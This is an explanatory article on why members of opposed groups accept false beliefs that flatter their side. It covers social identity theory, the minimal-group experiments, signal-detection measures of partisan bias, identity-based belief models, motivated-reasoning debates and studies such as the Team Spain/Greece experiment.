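# Group identity and false beliefs: why being accurate can cost members of opposed groups

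## What is a group-congruent false belief, and how is it measured?

A group-congruent false belief is a false belief that makes the holder's own group look good or a rival group look bad. Psychologists and political scientists study such beliefs mostly in party politics, but sports fans, nations and ethnic groups hold them too. According to the social-identity account, a prominent explanation, people get belonging and status from their groups, so they can benefit from accepting a flattering claim whether or not it is true. Other researchers attribute these errors to careless thinking, or to the different beliefs that members of each group already hold. Here, the in-group is the group a person belongs to, the out-group is its rival, and a congenial claim is one that favours the in-group over the out-group, whether it is true or false.

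One example comes from a football game between Dartmouth College and Princeton on 23 November 1951, which was so rough that Princeton's star player left the field in the second quarter. Two psychologists, one from each college, later showed a film of the game to students on both campuses and asked them to note every infraction they saw. *They Saw a Game* (Hastorf and Cantril, 1954) reported the results. Dartmouth students saw about four infractions by each team, according to Dartmouth's archive, Rauner Library (2024). Princeton students also saw about four by their own team, but nearly ten by Dartmouth. A Dartmouth alumnus who watched a copy of the film saw no infractions and insisted that someone must have cut parts out. His belief that the film showed none flattered his college, but it was false, since Dartmouth's own students had counted about four infractions by their team.

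The students' counts of four and nearly ten can't both be right, so at least one group misjudged Dartmouth's play, but the counts alone don't show which. To measure this kind of error, researchers need claims they already know to be true or false.

### Social identity and the minimal-group experiments

Most of those students were only spectators. The theory most often used to explain why a team's conduct should matter to them comes from *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979), which defined social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they feel they belong to. Tajfel and Turner assumed that people want to think well of themselves, that a group's good or bad reputation affects its members' self-image, and that this reputation depends on how the group compares with particular other groups. People therefore want their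 in-group to compare favorably with some relevant out-group. When it doesn't, they try to leave for a better group or to make their own compare better.

For this comparison to occur, the person must feel like a member of the group, the quality being compared must matter to them, and the out-group must be a plausible rival. Turner tested the second condition with 144 male undergraduates. Teams of three discussed an issue, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, then rated their own team's work and another team's. Arts students, who believed verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own team more than science students did.

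Realistic conflict theory, the older explanation of group hostility, held that groups clash because they want the same scarce things. Tajfel and his colleagues designed the minimal-group experiments to remove that motive and see how people would treat other groups without it. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters privately told each participant that his answers put him in a particular group, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group, but they had actually assigned the groups at random. Each participant then divided money between pairs of anonymous people, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He never allocated money to himself.

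Many of the choices were fair, but participants also reliably favoured their own group, and some accepted less money for it to widen its lead. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, gives the example of choosing 11 points for the in-group and 9 for the out-group over 12 and 11, which gives the in-group one point less but doubles its lead. Tajfel had already written in Scientific American's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) that merely dividing people into groups seemed enough to start discrimination.

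One objection is that the participants were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those few didn't always act on it. They also asked why a hint from the experimenters would produce competition so much more easily than cooperation or random answers. Their reply is decent, but it leaves open whether people are competitive towards out-groups by disposition or have learned that groups are supposed to compete. Otten raises another worry, that participants may favour their own group because they expect its members to return the favour, which would make the favouritism self-interested. The basic effect has held up well. A 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, summarised by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, found favouritism in all 20 countries tested, though its strength varied.

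Newer research suggests that people discriminate even without groups. Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey ran seven experiments with over 1,400 people in the United Kingdom, none of whom were put into groups. Each participant chose a painting, estimated dots or flipped a coin, then learned one other person's result on the same task and gave that person money. People whose result matched got 43.1% more on average, according to the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), and even matching coin flips produced the effect. Some of the discrimination Tajfel saw may therefore come from a liking for similar individuals. That probably does not explain all of it, because Tajfel and Turner cite an earlier experiment in which openly random groups produced more discrimination than similarity between individuals did. Both findings could be right if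 people give some extra money to those similar to them and more to those who share their group label.

For false beliefs, the larger gap is that these participants were handing out money, and nobody asked them whether a claim was true. The favouritism is also clearest for good things. Otten reports that arbitrary labels have no reliable effect when people hand out punishments or assign bad traits, although later results are mixed. So the experiments better explain why someone might accept praise of the in-group than why they might accept slander of the out-group.

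Later psychologists extended the study of group identity from money to beliefs. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, credit Van Bavel and Pereira (2018) with a social-identity account of misinformation, in which people protect beliefs central to their identity. On this account, a politician's supporters accept false information that reflects well on the politician and dismiss true information that reflects badly, while critics accept false information that reflects badly and dismiss true information that reflects well.

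### Believing, endorsing and sharing

A person can believe a claim, endorse it or share it, and studies often fail to distinguish the three. Believing it means taking it to be true. Endorsing it means saying or showing that one accepts it, for instance by ticking "true" in a survey, which some people do insincerely. Sharing it means sending it to others, which people may do because it is funny or embarrasses the other side. Researchers can't observe belief directly, so they infer it from endorsements and shares.

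Sharing a claim is especially weak evidence of believing it. In June 2021 Gawronski and colleagues showed 373 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, 60 political headlines, with 15 in each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. They randomly assigned half of the participants to judge whether each claim was true and the other half to say whether they would consider sharing it online. The first group could tell true headlines from false ones to a considerable extent. The second group would share far fewer headlines than the first group judged true, but they were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. Both groups showed a similarly large preference for headlines that favored their own party.

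These shares were hypothetical, and people may behave differently on their own accounts. Still, counting shares of a false story to estimate how many people believe it probably measures, in large part, how well the story suits the people sharing it.

A congenial claim can be true, as half of the congenial headlines in that experiment were. Accepting such a claim is an error only when it is false, and rejecting a true but uncongenial claim is also an error.

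Every group has claims that suit it. In "Deflategate", a scandal over underinflated footballs, fans could believe that the New England Patriots quarterback Tom Brady was the victim of unseen forces or that he had benefited from them, according to a Dartmouth (2016) news release. Political scientists questioned nearly 3,000 people about the scandal, and Dartmouth reports that perceptions varied with team loyalty. One theory the researchers asked about, that a judge had overturned Brady's punishment because of his fame and wealth, would suit fans of a rival team.

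Some earlier research suggested that the American right is more prone than the left to accept false claims that damage its opponents. *Is the Political Right More Credulous?* (2020) reports no evidence of this asymmetry in an experiment designed to reveal it, conducted on a representative sample of Americans. Even if groups are equally ready to believe false claims, more of those claims may circulate in one group than in another.

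### Telling bias apart from inaccuracy

Suppose that a person judges 40 claims, ten of each kind, and answers like this:

| Kind of claim | Called true | Called false |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial, true | 8 | 2 |
| Congenial, false | 4 | 6 |
| Uncongenial, true | 6 | 4 |
| Uncongenial, false | 2 | 8 |

Truth discernment is how well the person tells true claims from false ones. The simplest score is the number of true claims the person accepted minus the number of false claims they accepted: (8 + 6) − (4 + 2) = 8. A perfect judge would score 20, and someone who called everything true would score 0.

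Partisan bias is the tendency to accept congenial claims more readily than uncongenial ones, whether or not they are true. Here the score is the number of congenial claims the person accepted minus the number of uncongenial claims they accepted: (8 + 4) − (6 + 2) = 4. Someone with no bias would score 0.

This person gets 14 of 20 claims right on each side, but the mix of mistakes differs. The person believes four false congenial claims and rejects two true ones, but believes two false uncongenial claims and rejects four true ones. If the answers are sincere, the four false congenial claims the person believes are the group-congruent false beliefs.

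Many researchers use signal detection theory for the same job, a mathematical method for separating how well someone detects something from how ready they are to say yes. It treats each claim as seeming more or less plausible to the person, who calls a claim true once it passes some cut-off. That cut-off is the acceptance threshold. The method needs two proportions: the hit rate H, which is the share of true claims the person calls true, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the share of false claims the person calls true. A function called z then converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.6 becomes 0.25, 0.8 becomes 0.84, and proportions below a half become the matching negative numbers. Truth sensitivity, the signal-detection version of discernment, and the threshold are then:

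d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

For the congenial claims, H is 0.8 and FA is 0.4, so d′ = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 and c = −0.5 × (0.84 − 0.25) ≈ −0.29. For the uncongenial claims, H is 0.6 and FA is 0.2, so d′ is again 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09, but c is about +0.29. This person tells true claims from false ones equally well on both sides, but the lower c for congenial claims means that those claims need less plausibility to be accepted. The difference between the two thresholds, about 0.59, is the signal-detection measure of partisan bias.

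The choice of measure affects who counts as biased. Gawronski and colleagues point out that some earlier researchers defined partisan bias as worse discernment for congenial claims than for uncongenial ones. By that definition, the person in the table has no bias, despite accepting twice as many congenial falsehoods as uncongenial ones.

Real people are fairly similar to the imaginary person, but less accurate. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 274 American Democrats and Republicans judge 80 political headlines. Participants' average sensitivity was 0.52, about half the imaginary person's, and the average gap between their thresholds was 0.66, slightly larger than the imaginary person's. They called 28% of the false headlines true, close to the 30% in the table. But they accepted only 46% of the true headlines, compared with 70% in the table,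 so much of their inaccuracy came from doubting true headlines.

*Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found a similar pattern for politicians' statements. A journal reviewed the study's plan before the results were known. Agreeing with a statement's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on how readily people called it true, but only about 0.08 on how well they told true statements from false ones.

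These scores depend on which claims researchers choose and how they present them. In many studies of fake news, the false stories came with a dubious source and the true ones with a mainstream source, so participants could score well by recognising the outlet. Gawronski and colleagues left the sources off for this reason.

A gap between thresholds can also have different causes. Someone may judge congenial claims more leniently to protect an identity, or because those claims fit what they already believe. Hubeny and colleagues expected a larger gap among people who have a strong need to belong or who identify strongly with like-minded people. In their political study, identifying with like-minded people was unrelated to the gap. A stronger need to belong went with a slightly smaller gap, and that link weakened once they accounted for party. These results count somewhat against the social-identity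 account, although general questionnaires about belonging could easily miss a person's attachment to one party.

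## Why might a false belief be worth more to a member than a true one?

A person can gain from a belief in two ways. A true belief helps when they have to act on it, and a belief their friends share keeps them in good standing. According to the social-identity account, members accept a congenial falsehood when that standing is worth more to them than the truth. Hubeny and colleagues found little support for this idea in their questionnaires about belonging, but it is hard to say what a fair test would be without a more exact account of how the two gains compete. Van Bavel and Pereira give a formula for this in *The partisan brain*.

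### The identity-based model

Van Bavel and Pereira treat believing as a choice, borrowing from economic models in which the brain puts a value on each option and picks the highest. In their account, the brain values each candidate belief by the benefits likely to come from holding it, and the person adopts the one with the highest value. Afterwards, perhaps once the person has voiced the belief or acted on it, the brain registers how well things turned out and adjusts its later valuations.

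The benefits depend on the person's goals. One is the accuracy goal, the wish to hold true beliefs. The others are identity goals, which a group can satisfy. Each goal has a weight, w, for how much it matters to that person at that moment:

V = w1 × Accuracy − (w2 × Belonging + w3 × Epistemic + w4 × Existential + w5 × Status + w6 × System + w7 × Moral + … )

A person believes the facts if V, the value of the accurate belief, is above zero, and adopts the group's belief if V is below zero.

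| Goal | What the person wants | How a party can serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging | Lasting, friendly ties with others | Rallies and events |
| Epistemic | Order, predictability and definite answers | Leaders, partisan media and think tanks that supply a position |
| Existential | Van Bavel and Pereira give no definition; psychologists usually mean safety and a sense of meaning | A promise of protection from some threat |
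| Status | Rank and power | Winning elections |
| System | To see existing institutions as legitimate | Defence of national traditions |
| Moral | Guidance on right and wrong | A programme that shows which values are proper |

The dots at the end of the formula stand for any other goals a group might serve, such as the wish to be distinctive.

Van Bavel and Pereira's example is the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. Trump's supporters were more likely than Hillary Clinton's supporters or non-voters to mistake a photograph of Barack Obama's 2009 crowd for Trump's. A Republican who has seen pictures of both crowds might then hear Trump's press secretary announce that Trump's was bigger. Agreeing with him would serve belonging, because he is a fellow Republican, and status, because his claim puts her president ahead of the other party's. It would also serve system goals, because the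 inauguration is a national tradition, and moral goals, because she feels she owes the president loyalty.

This example uses made-up numbers and, besides accuracy, counts only belonging and status. Suppose the correct answer is worth 6 to her for accuracy, with a weight of 0.5, which gives 3. Agreeing with the press secretary is worth 4 for belonging, with a weight of 0.6, and 3 for status, with a weight of 0.4, which gives 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6. So V = 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and she sides with the press secretary. If the weight on accuracy rises to 0.7, perhaps because she is writing a newspaper article about the crowds, the accuracy term becomes 4.2, V becomes +0.6, and she goes with the photographs. Her answer switches at a weight of 0.6, though she has learned nothing new about the crowds.

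The last step, in which outcomes feed back, could make such errors persist. If she repeats the press secretary's claim to her friends, she will soon find out whether they like it, but she will probably never suffer for being wrong about the size of the crowd. She therefore learns a good deal about what her friends want to hear and very little about the crowd.

Van Bavel and Pereira think these values can distort memory and perception as well as reasoning. They cite an experiment on memories of invented events, in which Democrats were more likely than Republicans to "remember" George W. Bush on holiday during Hurricane Katrina, and Republicans were more likely to "remember" Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. They call the evidence on perception controversial. They also allow for a simpler possibility, that the Republican sees which crowd was bigger but won't say so.

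### When loyalty and truth point the same way

The minus sign in the formula applies only when the group wants its members to believe something false, which is often not the case. When the party is right about a question, the same wish to belong leads its members to the correct answer. Van Bavel and Pereira also describe groups that prize accuracy for its own sake, such as scientists, investigative journalists and jurors. For their members the terms add, so with the numbers above the accurate belief would be worth 3 + 3.6 = 6.6.

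In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (2016), Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, reports a study in which judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public worked through problems about ambiguous statutes. The experimenters varied the facts to provoke politically biased answers. The public and the law students gave biased answers, but the judges and lawyers did not, although their values differed just as much. Kahan attributes this to habits of mind that lawyers acquire through training and practice, and he doesn't expect those habits to protect them from bias outside their own field. Van Bavel and Pereira would put more weight on how strongly people identify with a profession and its norms. The law students' results fit Kahan's explanation slightly better, because the students had already chosen the profession but had not yet practised it.

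Members' loyalty may be useful even if their group doesn't value accuracy. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel (2024) disputes the common assumption that partisan motives and truth-seeking are fundamentally opposed. Martel argues that political motivation may be what leads social media users to write many good fact-checks of one another's posts. That seems plausible, since partisans have reason to look for the other side's mistakes. If Martel is right, the minus sign in the formula is correct in only some situations, and a researcher has to find out whether it applies before using the formula.

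The 2018 formula also largely leaves out where evidence comes from. Van Bavel and Pereira add only that a high weight on accuracy helps people who have access to factual information. *Updating the identity-based model of belief* (Van Bavel, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) makes access to information part of the model, so that a person's party also affects whether they look for more evidence, where they look and which sources they trust. In this version, a member who sincerely wants the truth could check a false claim with three outlets she trusts and still believe it because all three belong to her side, and raising her accuracy weight would only make her check more often.

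### Why the error costs so little

Kahan argues that on many political questions an individual gains almost nothing from being right. An ordinary person, he says, doesn't matter enough as a consumer, a voter or a voice in public debate to affect how much the planet warms or whether a carbon tax passes, so her mistakes about climate change do her no harm. But if people around her treat opinions on the climate as a sign of whose side someone is on, an opinion they reject could lose her the support of friends, family or colleagues she depends on.

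Suppose that in a country of a million people, a good climate policy would be worth $1,000 to each person, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Being right is then worth a tenth of a cent to any one person. If holding the accurate view would also cost her $50 in lost favours and invitations, she is better off with the false one, and so is everyone else in her position. But if they all choose it, the policy fails and each of them has given up $1,000 to save $50. Kahan calls this the "tragedy of the science communication commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each of them gains by adding another animal.

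The calculation assumes that she counts only her own share of the benefit. If she cares about her fellow citizens as much as herself, her one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a billion dollars of benefit is worth $1,000 on average, far more than the $50. Many people do seem to care about how their politics affects others, so Kahan's argument probably holds only if they rarely think of their opinions as having any effect at all.

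Kahan's argument predicts less bias on questions that affect people directly as parents, workers or investors, because a false belief about their children's health or their savings can hurt them. Problems arise when group members treat a personal matter, such as whether to take a vaccine, as a sign of loyalty, because a mistake there can harm the person who makes it.

Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, calls what people do under this pressure identity-protective cognition, and defines it as selectively crediting and dismissing evidence to match the beliefs that prevail in one's group. For example, someone protecting an identity finds a good study of gun laws convincing if it favours her side and flawed if it doesn't, whereas a careful reader would give it the same weight either way.

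The economist Bryan Caplan had already made a similar argument in his 2007 book *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, under the name "rational irrationality". Caplan argues that people enjoy holding some beliefs, and that they think less carefully when being wrong does them less harm. A shopkeeper who misjudges his customers loses money, so he thinks carefully about them. Being wrong about foreign trade does him almost no harm, because his vote will almost certainly not decide an election, so he can believe whatever he finds satisfying. Economists had long used similar reasoning to explain why voters don't bother to learn about politics. Caplan wanted to explain why many voters also have firm opinions that are wrong in predictable directions.

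Caplan and Kahan disagree over the word "rational". Kahan thinks politically motivated reasoning reflects too much rationality, partly because people who were good with numbers were especially partisan when he gave them data on gun control. Caplan objected in *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, a post on his blog Bet On It, asking why "being rational if and only if it helps your cause" shouldn't count as too little rationality. He conceded only that a little rationality is a dangerous thing.

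Much of the disagreement between Kahan and Caplan is about terms. Kahan asks whether people serve their own interests and Caplan asks whether they follow the evidence, so a member who argues skilfully for a comforting falsehood meets only Kahan's standard. But their accounts also differ on the facts. Caplan's voters let their standards slip because being wrong has no consequences for them, so they should think less about politics than about their own affairs. Kahan's may think harder, because a good defence of the group's position benefits them. Caplan's voters also enjoy the belief itself, so they would keep it even if nobody else knew what they thought, whereas the beliefs of Kahan's voters depend much more on how other people judge them.

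### Changing one's mind by degrees

In Van Bavel and Pereira's formula one belief wins outright. In life, people often move part of the way towards the evidence and stop. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, proposed a model that allows for this. Their imaginary person has a starting belief, sees some evidence, and settles on the new belief with the highest score:

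score = (how much she likes holding the belief) + α × (how well it fits the evidence) − λ × (how far it is from her starting belief)

The number α is how much she cares about fitting the evidence, so it resembles the accuracy weight. The number λ is how hard it is for her to change her beliefs. Hyland and Albarracin measure how far her beliefs move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If λ is close to zero, she can come to believe almost anything she would like to be true, and if it is enormous, she never changes her mind.

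They argue that some of the harm from changing one's mind is social. Someone who gives up a belief that marks membership of a group may be ridiculed, lose the others' trust or be excluded. Their equations have no separate term for this harm, so they can only count it as part of how much the person likes holding the belief.

For a claim that is either true or false, the score implies that her final odds are her starting odds, multiplied by the strength of the evidence raised to the power α/λ, and by e^(u/λ), where u is how much she wants the claim to be true. Suppose she starts out thinking a congenial claim is 30% likely, then sees evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is false. If α and λ are both 1 and she has no wish either way (u = 0), the rule is the same as Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for updating on evidence, and she ends at 12.5%. With u = 1, she ends at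 28%, barely below where she started. A member of the rival group who wants the claim to be false just as much (u = −1), with the same starting belief and evidence, ends at 5%.

Hyland and Albarracin's computer simulations produced the same pattern. Two simulated people with identical starting beliefs and evidence but opposite wishes ended far apart when α and λ were low, and closer together as either rose. A high α makes both follow the evidence, while a high λ just keeps both near their starting beliefs, so two groups can agree without either having learned anything.

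Researchers have so far tested the model only on simulated people. It improves on the 2018 formula by including the starting belief, so it can represent both someone who is wrong because she had bad information and someone who is wrong because she wants to be. An open question is whether the model should use the real social penalty or the one she imagines. Hyland and Albarracin cite studies in which American partisans expected much more backlash for dissent than they received. If that is typical, the model should use the imagined penalty.

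### Can anyone measure the weights?

All of these models can easily become circular. If a member accepts her party's false claim, one can say that her identity goals outweighed accuracy, and if she rejects it, that accuracy mattered more. Because the 2018 formula includes a term for "other goals", it could fit any belief. To explain a belief, researchers need to estimate the weights from something other than the belief itself, and Van Bavel and Pereira don't provide a way to do this. It's also unclear what unit could measure both belonging and accuracy.

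Van Bavel and Pereira predict that people with a strong need to belong will more readily adopt their party's beliefs, unless they can meet that need elsewhere. Hubeny and colleagues used questionnaires to ask people about their needs and found, if anything, a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

Another approach is to ask people about their own beliefs. In *Dimensions of Identity-Representing Belief*, people rated their beliefs on features that might mark a belief as an expression of identity, such as how important it was to them. How much a belief expressed identity was unrelated to how much it aimed at the facts, so people evidently don't feel a trade-off between the two. The trade-off may be less common than the formula suggests, or people may not be able to see it in themselves, since hardly anyone would say they hold a belief to please their friends.

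The most convincing method is to change a weight deliberately and see whether the belief changes too. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* points out that without such experiments, researchers can't easily tell whether partisans disagree because of their motives or because they have read different news. Van Bavel and Pereira cite experiments in which paying people for correct answers reduced partisan bias, as a higher accuracy weight should. But in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) showed 1,344 American liberals and conservatives politically sensitive statements that they were unlikely to have seen before, and payment did not eliminate the partisan pattern. This result doesn't refute the model, because people without the relevant facts can't become accurate just by wanting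 to. But that explanation makes the model harder to refute, since a drop in bias after payment supports it, while a failure to drop can be blamed on a lack of information.

Kahan has a different objection to paying people for correct answers. Voters don't earn money for correct beliefs about gun laws, so payment gives them a motive that they lack in ordinary life. Caplan fully agrees with him on this point. Payment experiments can therefore show that people answer differently when accuracy matters more to them, but not how much it normally matters.

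Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023), in *Identity concerns drive belief*, compared the identity account with two rivals. People might prefer certain political news because it supports their values, because it fits the stereotypes they already hold, or, on the identity account, because it lets them think well of their own party and badly of the other. The paper favoured the identity account. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, by a different group, modelled individual judgements from a later account by Van Bavel, using measures of thinking style, familiarity with the claim, partisan bias and polarization. It did not measure belonging or status, so even an excellent fit would not be evidence about the identity goals in the formula. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reports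 an analysis in which partisan motivation was the best single explanation of sharing misinformation, but sharing is a poor guide to belief.

For now, the formula is useful only for predicting direction. A member will be readier to accept a belief if it brings her more approval, and less ready if being wrong does her more harm. The numbers, including those in the example above, don't mean much.

### What the brain scans add

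Van Bavel and Pereira first write that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, may be responsible for the weighing. Later they state as fact that the computations take place in the overlapping ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Both regions are known for their part in ordinary choices between rewards. Extending this to political beliefs is a reasonable guess, but it needs its own evidence.

*The role of political devotion in sharing partisan misinformation* (Pretus, Harris and colleagues, 2023) came closer than most studies to providing some evidence. Van Bavel was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent test. They surveyed 1,609 conservatives and far-right partisans in Spain and the United States, and asked how likely they were to share social media posts containing misinformation. Some posts touched on sacred values, commitments that people refuse to trade for material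 gain, and others on subjects such as roads and waste management. Far-right voters in Spain were more willing to share the posts than centre-right voters, especially when the posts concerned sacred values such as immigration. This held after the researchers allowed for how familiar the issue was and how strongly people felt about it.

Neither fact-check labels nor prompts to think about accuracy had a significant effect on the Spanish voters. In the United States, a label like Twitter's slightly reduced sharing among Republicans, but not among those who felt personally at one with Trump. If prompts to think about accuracy raise the accuracy weight at all, they evidently didn't raise it enough for these people.

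The researchers then scanned the brains of 36 supporters of Vox, a Spanish far-right party, as they decided whether to share such posts. Posts about sacred values produced more activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the inferior frontal cortex and the precuneus (Dolan, 2023, *Neuroimaging study provides insight into misinformation sharing among politically devoted conservatives*). Researchers associate these regions with guessing what other people think and following social norms. Pretus took the result to mean that people share such posts partly to show that they belong.

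That interpretation fits the social-identity account, but the scans don't support the claim about where the weighing happens. Neither of the two regions that Van Bavel and Pereira named is on Dolan's list. The volunteers were also deciding what to share, so the scans can't show how people came to hold their beliefs. Pretus acknowledged that without a control group, it's unclear whether far-left supporters, or partisans of any kind, would respond in the same way. More generally, each of these regions is involved in many kinds of thinking, so activity in one that helps with social norms doesn't prove that a person was thinking about norms.

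Niazi is just as cautious in a more recent survey of the field, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026). He found direct brain-scan evidence on social rank and ownership, but much less on people's sense of being one with a group. He presents the idea that the brain's valuation regions connect status with belief as a hypothesis for others to test. Niazi is a pharmaceutical scientist and describes himself as an outsider to the subject, but Pretus and colleagues' results don't justify a stronger claim either.

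### The doomsday cult

Van Bavel and Pereira suspected that strong partisans react to the failures of their party or leader much as one group of believers reacted to a failed prophecy in 1954. That year Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group undercover. They reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that when neither the saucers nor the flood came, the believers grew more committed and began seeking converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people relieve by finding a way to reconcile them.

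The study no longer supports that conclusion. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined UFO magazines of the time and newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers. Martin and her followers had recruited for months before the flood date. They published her messages in a magazine, planned a book and pressed their ideas on visiting teenagers. Afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. Kelly also shows that the psychologists treated similar events differently to suit their theory. They counted a visit in early December, when a cemetery-plot salesman heard the prophecy explained for over an hour, as part of a quiet period, but used an Air Force sergeant's similar experience on 18 December to illustrate vigorous recruiting.

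The researchers' own conduct may be an even bigger problem. Martin's followers believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had special spiritual standing, and he encouraged them. After the saucers failed to appear, he left the house and told Charles Laughead, one of Martin's closest followers, that his faith was weakening. Laughead replied by describing everything he had sacrificed: "I've cut every bridge. I've turned my back on the world." His reply describes well how much a believer can lose by changing his mind, but he gave it to comfort a psychologist who was pretending to have doubts. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. That message became the book's central evidence.

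Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief (*Alarm Bells Went Off*) that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general after the prophecy failed. He also doubts that the study's flaws much weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly replies that only continued belief in Martin's particular prophecy would count, since plenty of people believed in flying saucers. That seems the fairer standard for the claim Festinger and his colleagues made. Studies of other groups whose prophecies failed, including a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found that the failure hurt recruitment or conviction.

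The formula would work the same way if the cult had never existed. However, the further idea that members believe a claim more strongly after it is refuted has less support. According to the American Psychological Association's statement, such backfire effects are fairly rare. Partisans who learn that a congenial claim is false may well hold on to it, but the refutation seldom makes them surer of it.

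## Does identity bias judgement, or do opposed groups simply know different things?

Suppose a newspaper reports that a Democratic mayor took bribes, and a Republican reader believes it but a Democratic reader doesn't. The social-identity account explains this by what each of them wants to be true, since the story makes her side look better and his look worse. But the Republican may also have read about two other corrupt Democratic mayors in outlets the Democrat never sees, and she may trust this newspaper because it has been right before about things she could check. On this second explanation, which psychologists call differential knowledge, members of opposed groups judge claims in much the same way but disagree because they start from different information and trust different sources.

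Anyone who wants to correct false beliefs needs to know which explanation is right. If the Democrat only lacks information, someone can give it to him, but if he doesn't want the story to be true, he may hold any new information to a higher standard too. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* attributes partisan bias to both selective news exposure and motives.

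### Why comparing Democrats with Republicans can't settle it

Most of the evidence on partisan bias comes from comparing Democrats with Republicans, who differ in both identity and knowledge. A lifelong Democrat wants Democrats to look good, and has also spent years reading different news from a lifelong Republican. Either difference could explain the gap between thresholds that Hubeny and colleagues found in 2025. Researchers can adjust for participants' scores on a short politics quiz, but such a quiz misses most of what a person has picked up over the years about, say, the honesty of mayors.

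More data of the same sort doesn't settle the question. In four experiments with 2,423 people, Gawronski and colleagues found that partisan bias was unrelated to how well people told true headlines from false ones, and that it predicted who fell for the false ones better than that ability did. Bias was also stronger in people who felt more confident, but this fits both explanations, since people may feel sure of a congenial claim because they badly want it to be true or because everything they have read supports it. Gawronski told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the bias seemed to arise from overconfidence and from people's failure to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

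Even if motives do cause the bias, it is hard to tell which ones by studying the United States. According to *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, party identification and political values are so closely linked in two-party systems that researchers struggle to separate them. A Democrat who dismisses a study of gun laws could be defending his party or his convictions about guns. In countries with many parties, people with similar values often vote differently, so researchers have a better chance of telling party loyalty from conviction.

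### Team Spain and Team Greece

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this problem by giving people a new identity. In two experiments, 1,411 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, took a personality quiz that supposedly showed whether they belonged on Team Spain, on Team Greece or on no team. The researchers had actually assigned them at random, as Tajfel had done with his overestimators and admirers of Klee.

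Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some favoured Spain, such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece", and others favoured Greece. The researchers used signal detection theory to work out each person's truth sensitivity and acceptance thresholds.

People were assigned to teams at random, so members of Team Spain had no reason to know more about Spain than members of Team Greece did, and the researchers found no differences in prior knowledge. Yet people had a lower threshold for accepting claims that favoured their own team than claims that favoured the other. This is probably the best evidence that identity can bias judgements of truth even when groups don't differ in knowledge. It also extends the minimal-group experiments from decisions about money to judgements of truth.

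However, the result can't show how much of the bias between real parties comes from motives. A motive strong enough to produce bias in the laboratory may account for most of the bias among Democrats and Republicans, or for a small part of it, with differences in knowledge responsible for the rest.

Because the stakes were low, the effect could be stronger or weaker outside the experiment. Membership of Team Spain lasted only as long as the survey, and a party that someone has supported for thirty years presumably has a stronger pull. But a wrong answer about Greek Nobel Prizes harms nobody, so participants could indulge a mild preference that they might drop if the answer mattered. They also had no teammates to please, so we can learn little from the experiment about approval or exclusion, which are central to Kahan's argument. The result fits better with Tajfel and Turner's older idea that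 people want their group to compare well with others.

Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just joined Team Spain and then sees a list of statements about Spain and Greece can easily guess that she is supposed to root for Spain. Tajfel and Turner's reply to this objection is weaker here, because the study's purpose seems easier to guess.

The bias could also arise without any wishful thinking. A participant who believed the quiz might have concluded that she was rather like the Spanish. If she also thought of herself as clever, she could reasonably infer that Spain had won more Nobel Prizes. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the teams were random. The bias might well survive, as favouritism did in the earlier experiment with openly random groups.

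### Paying people to be accurate

Researchers can test how much motives matter among real partisans by changing their motives without changing what they know. Rathje and colleagues did this in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023) by offering money for accuracy. A bonus gives a partisan no information about the news, so if it makes her more accurate, she must already have had some information that she wasn't using.

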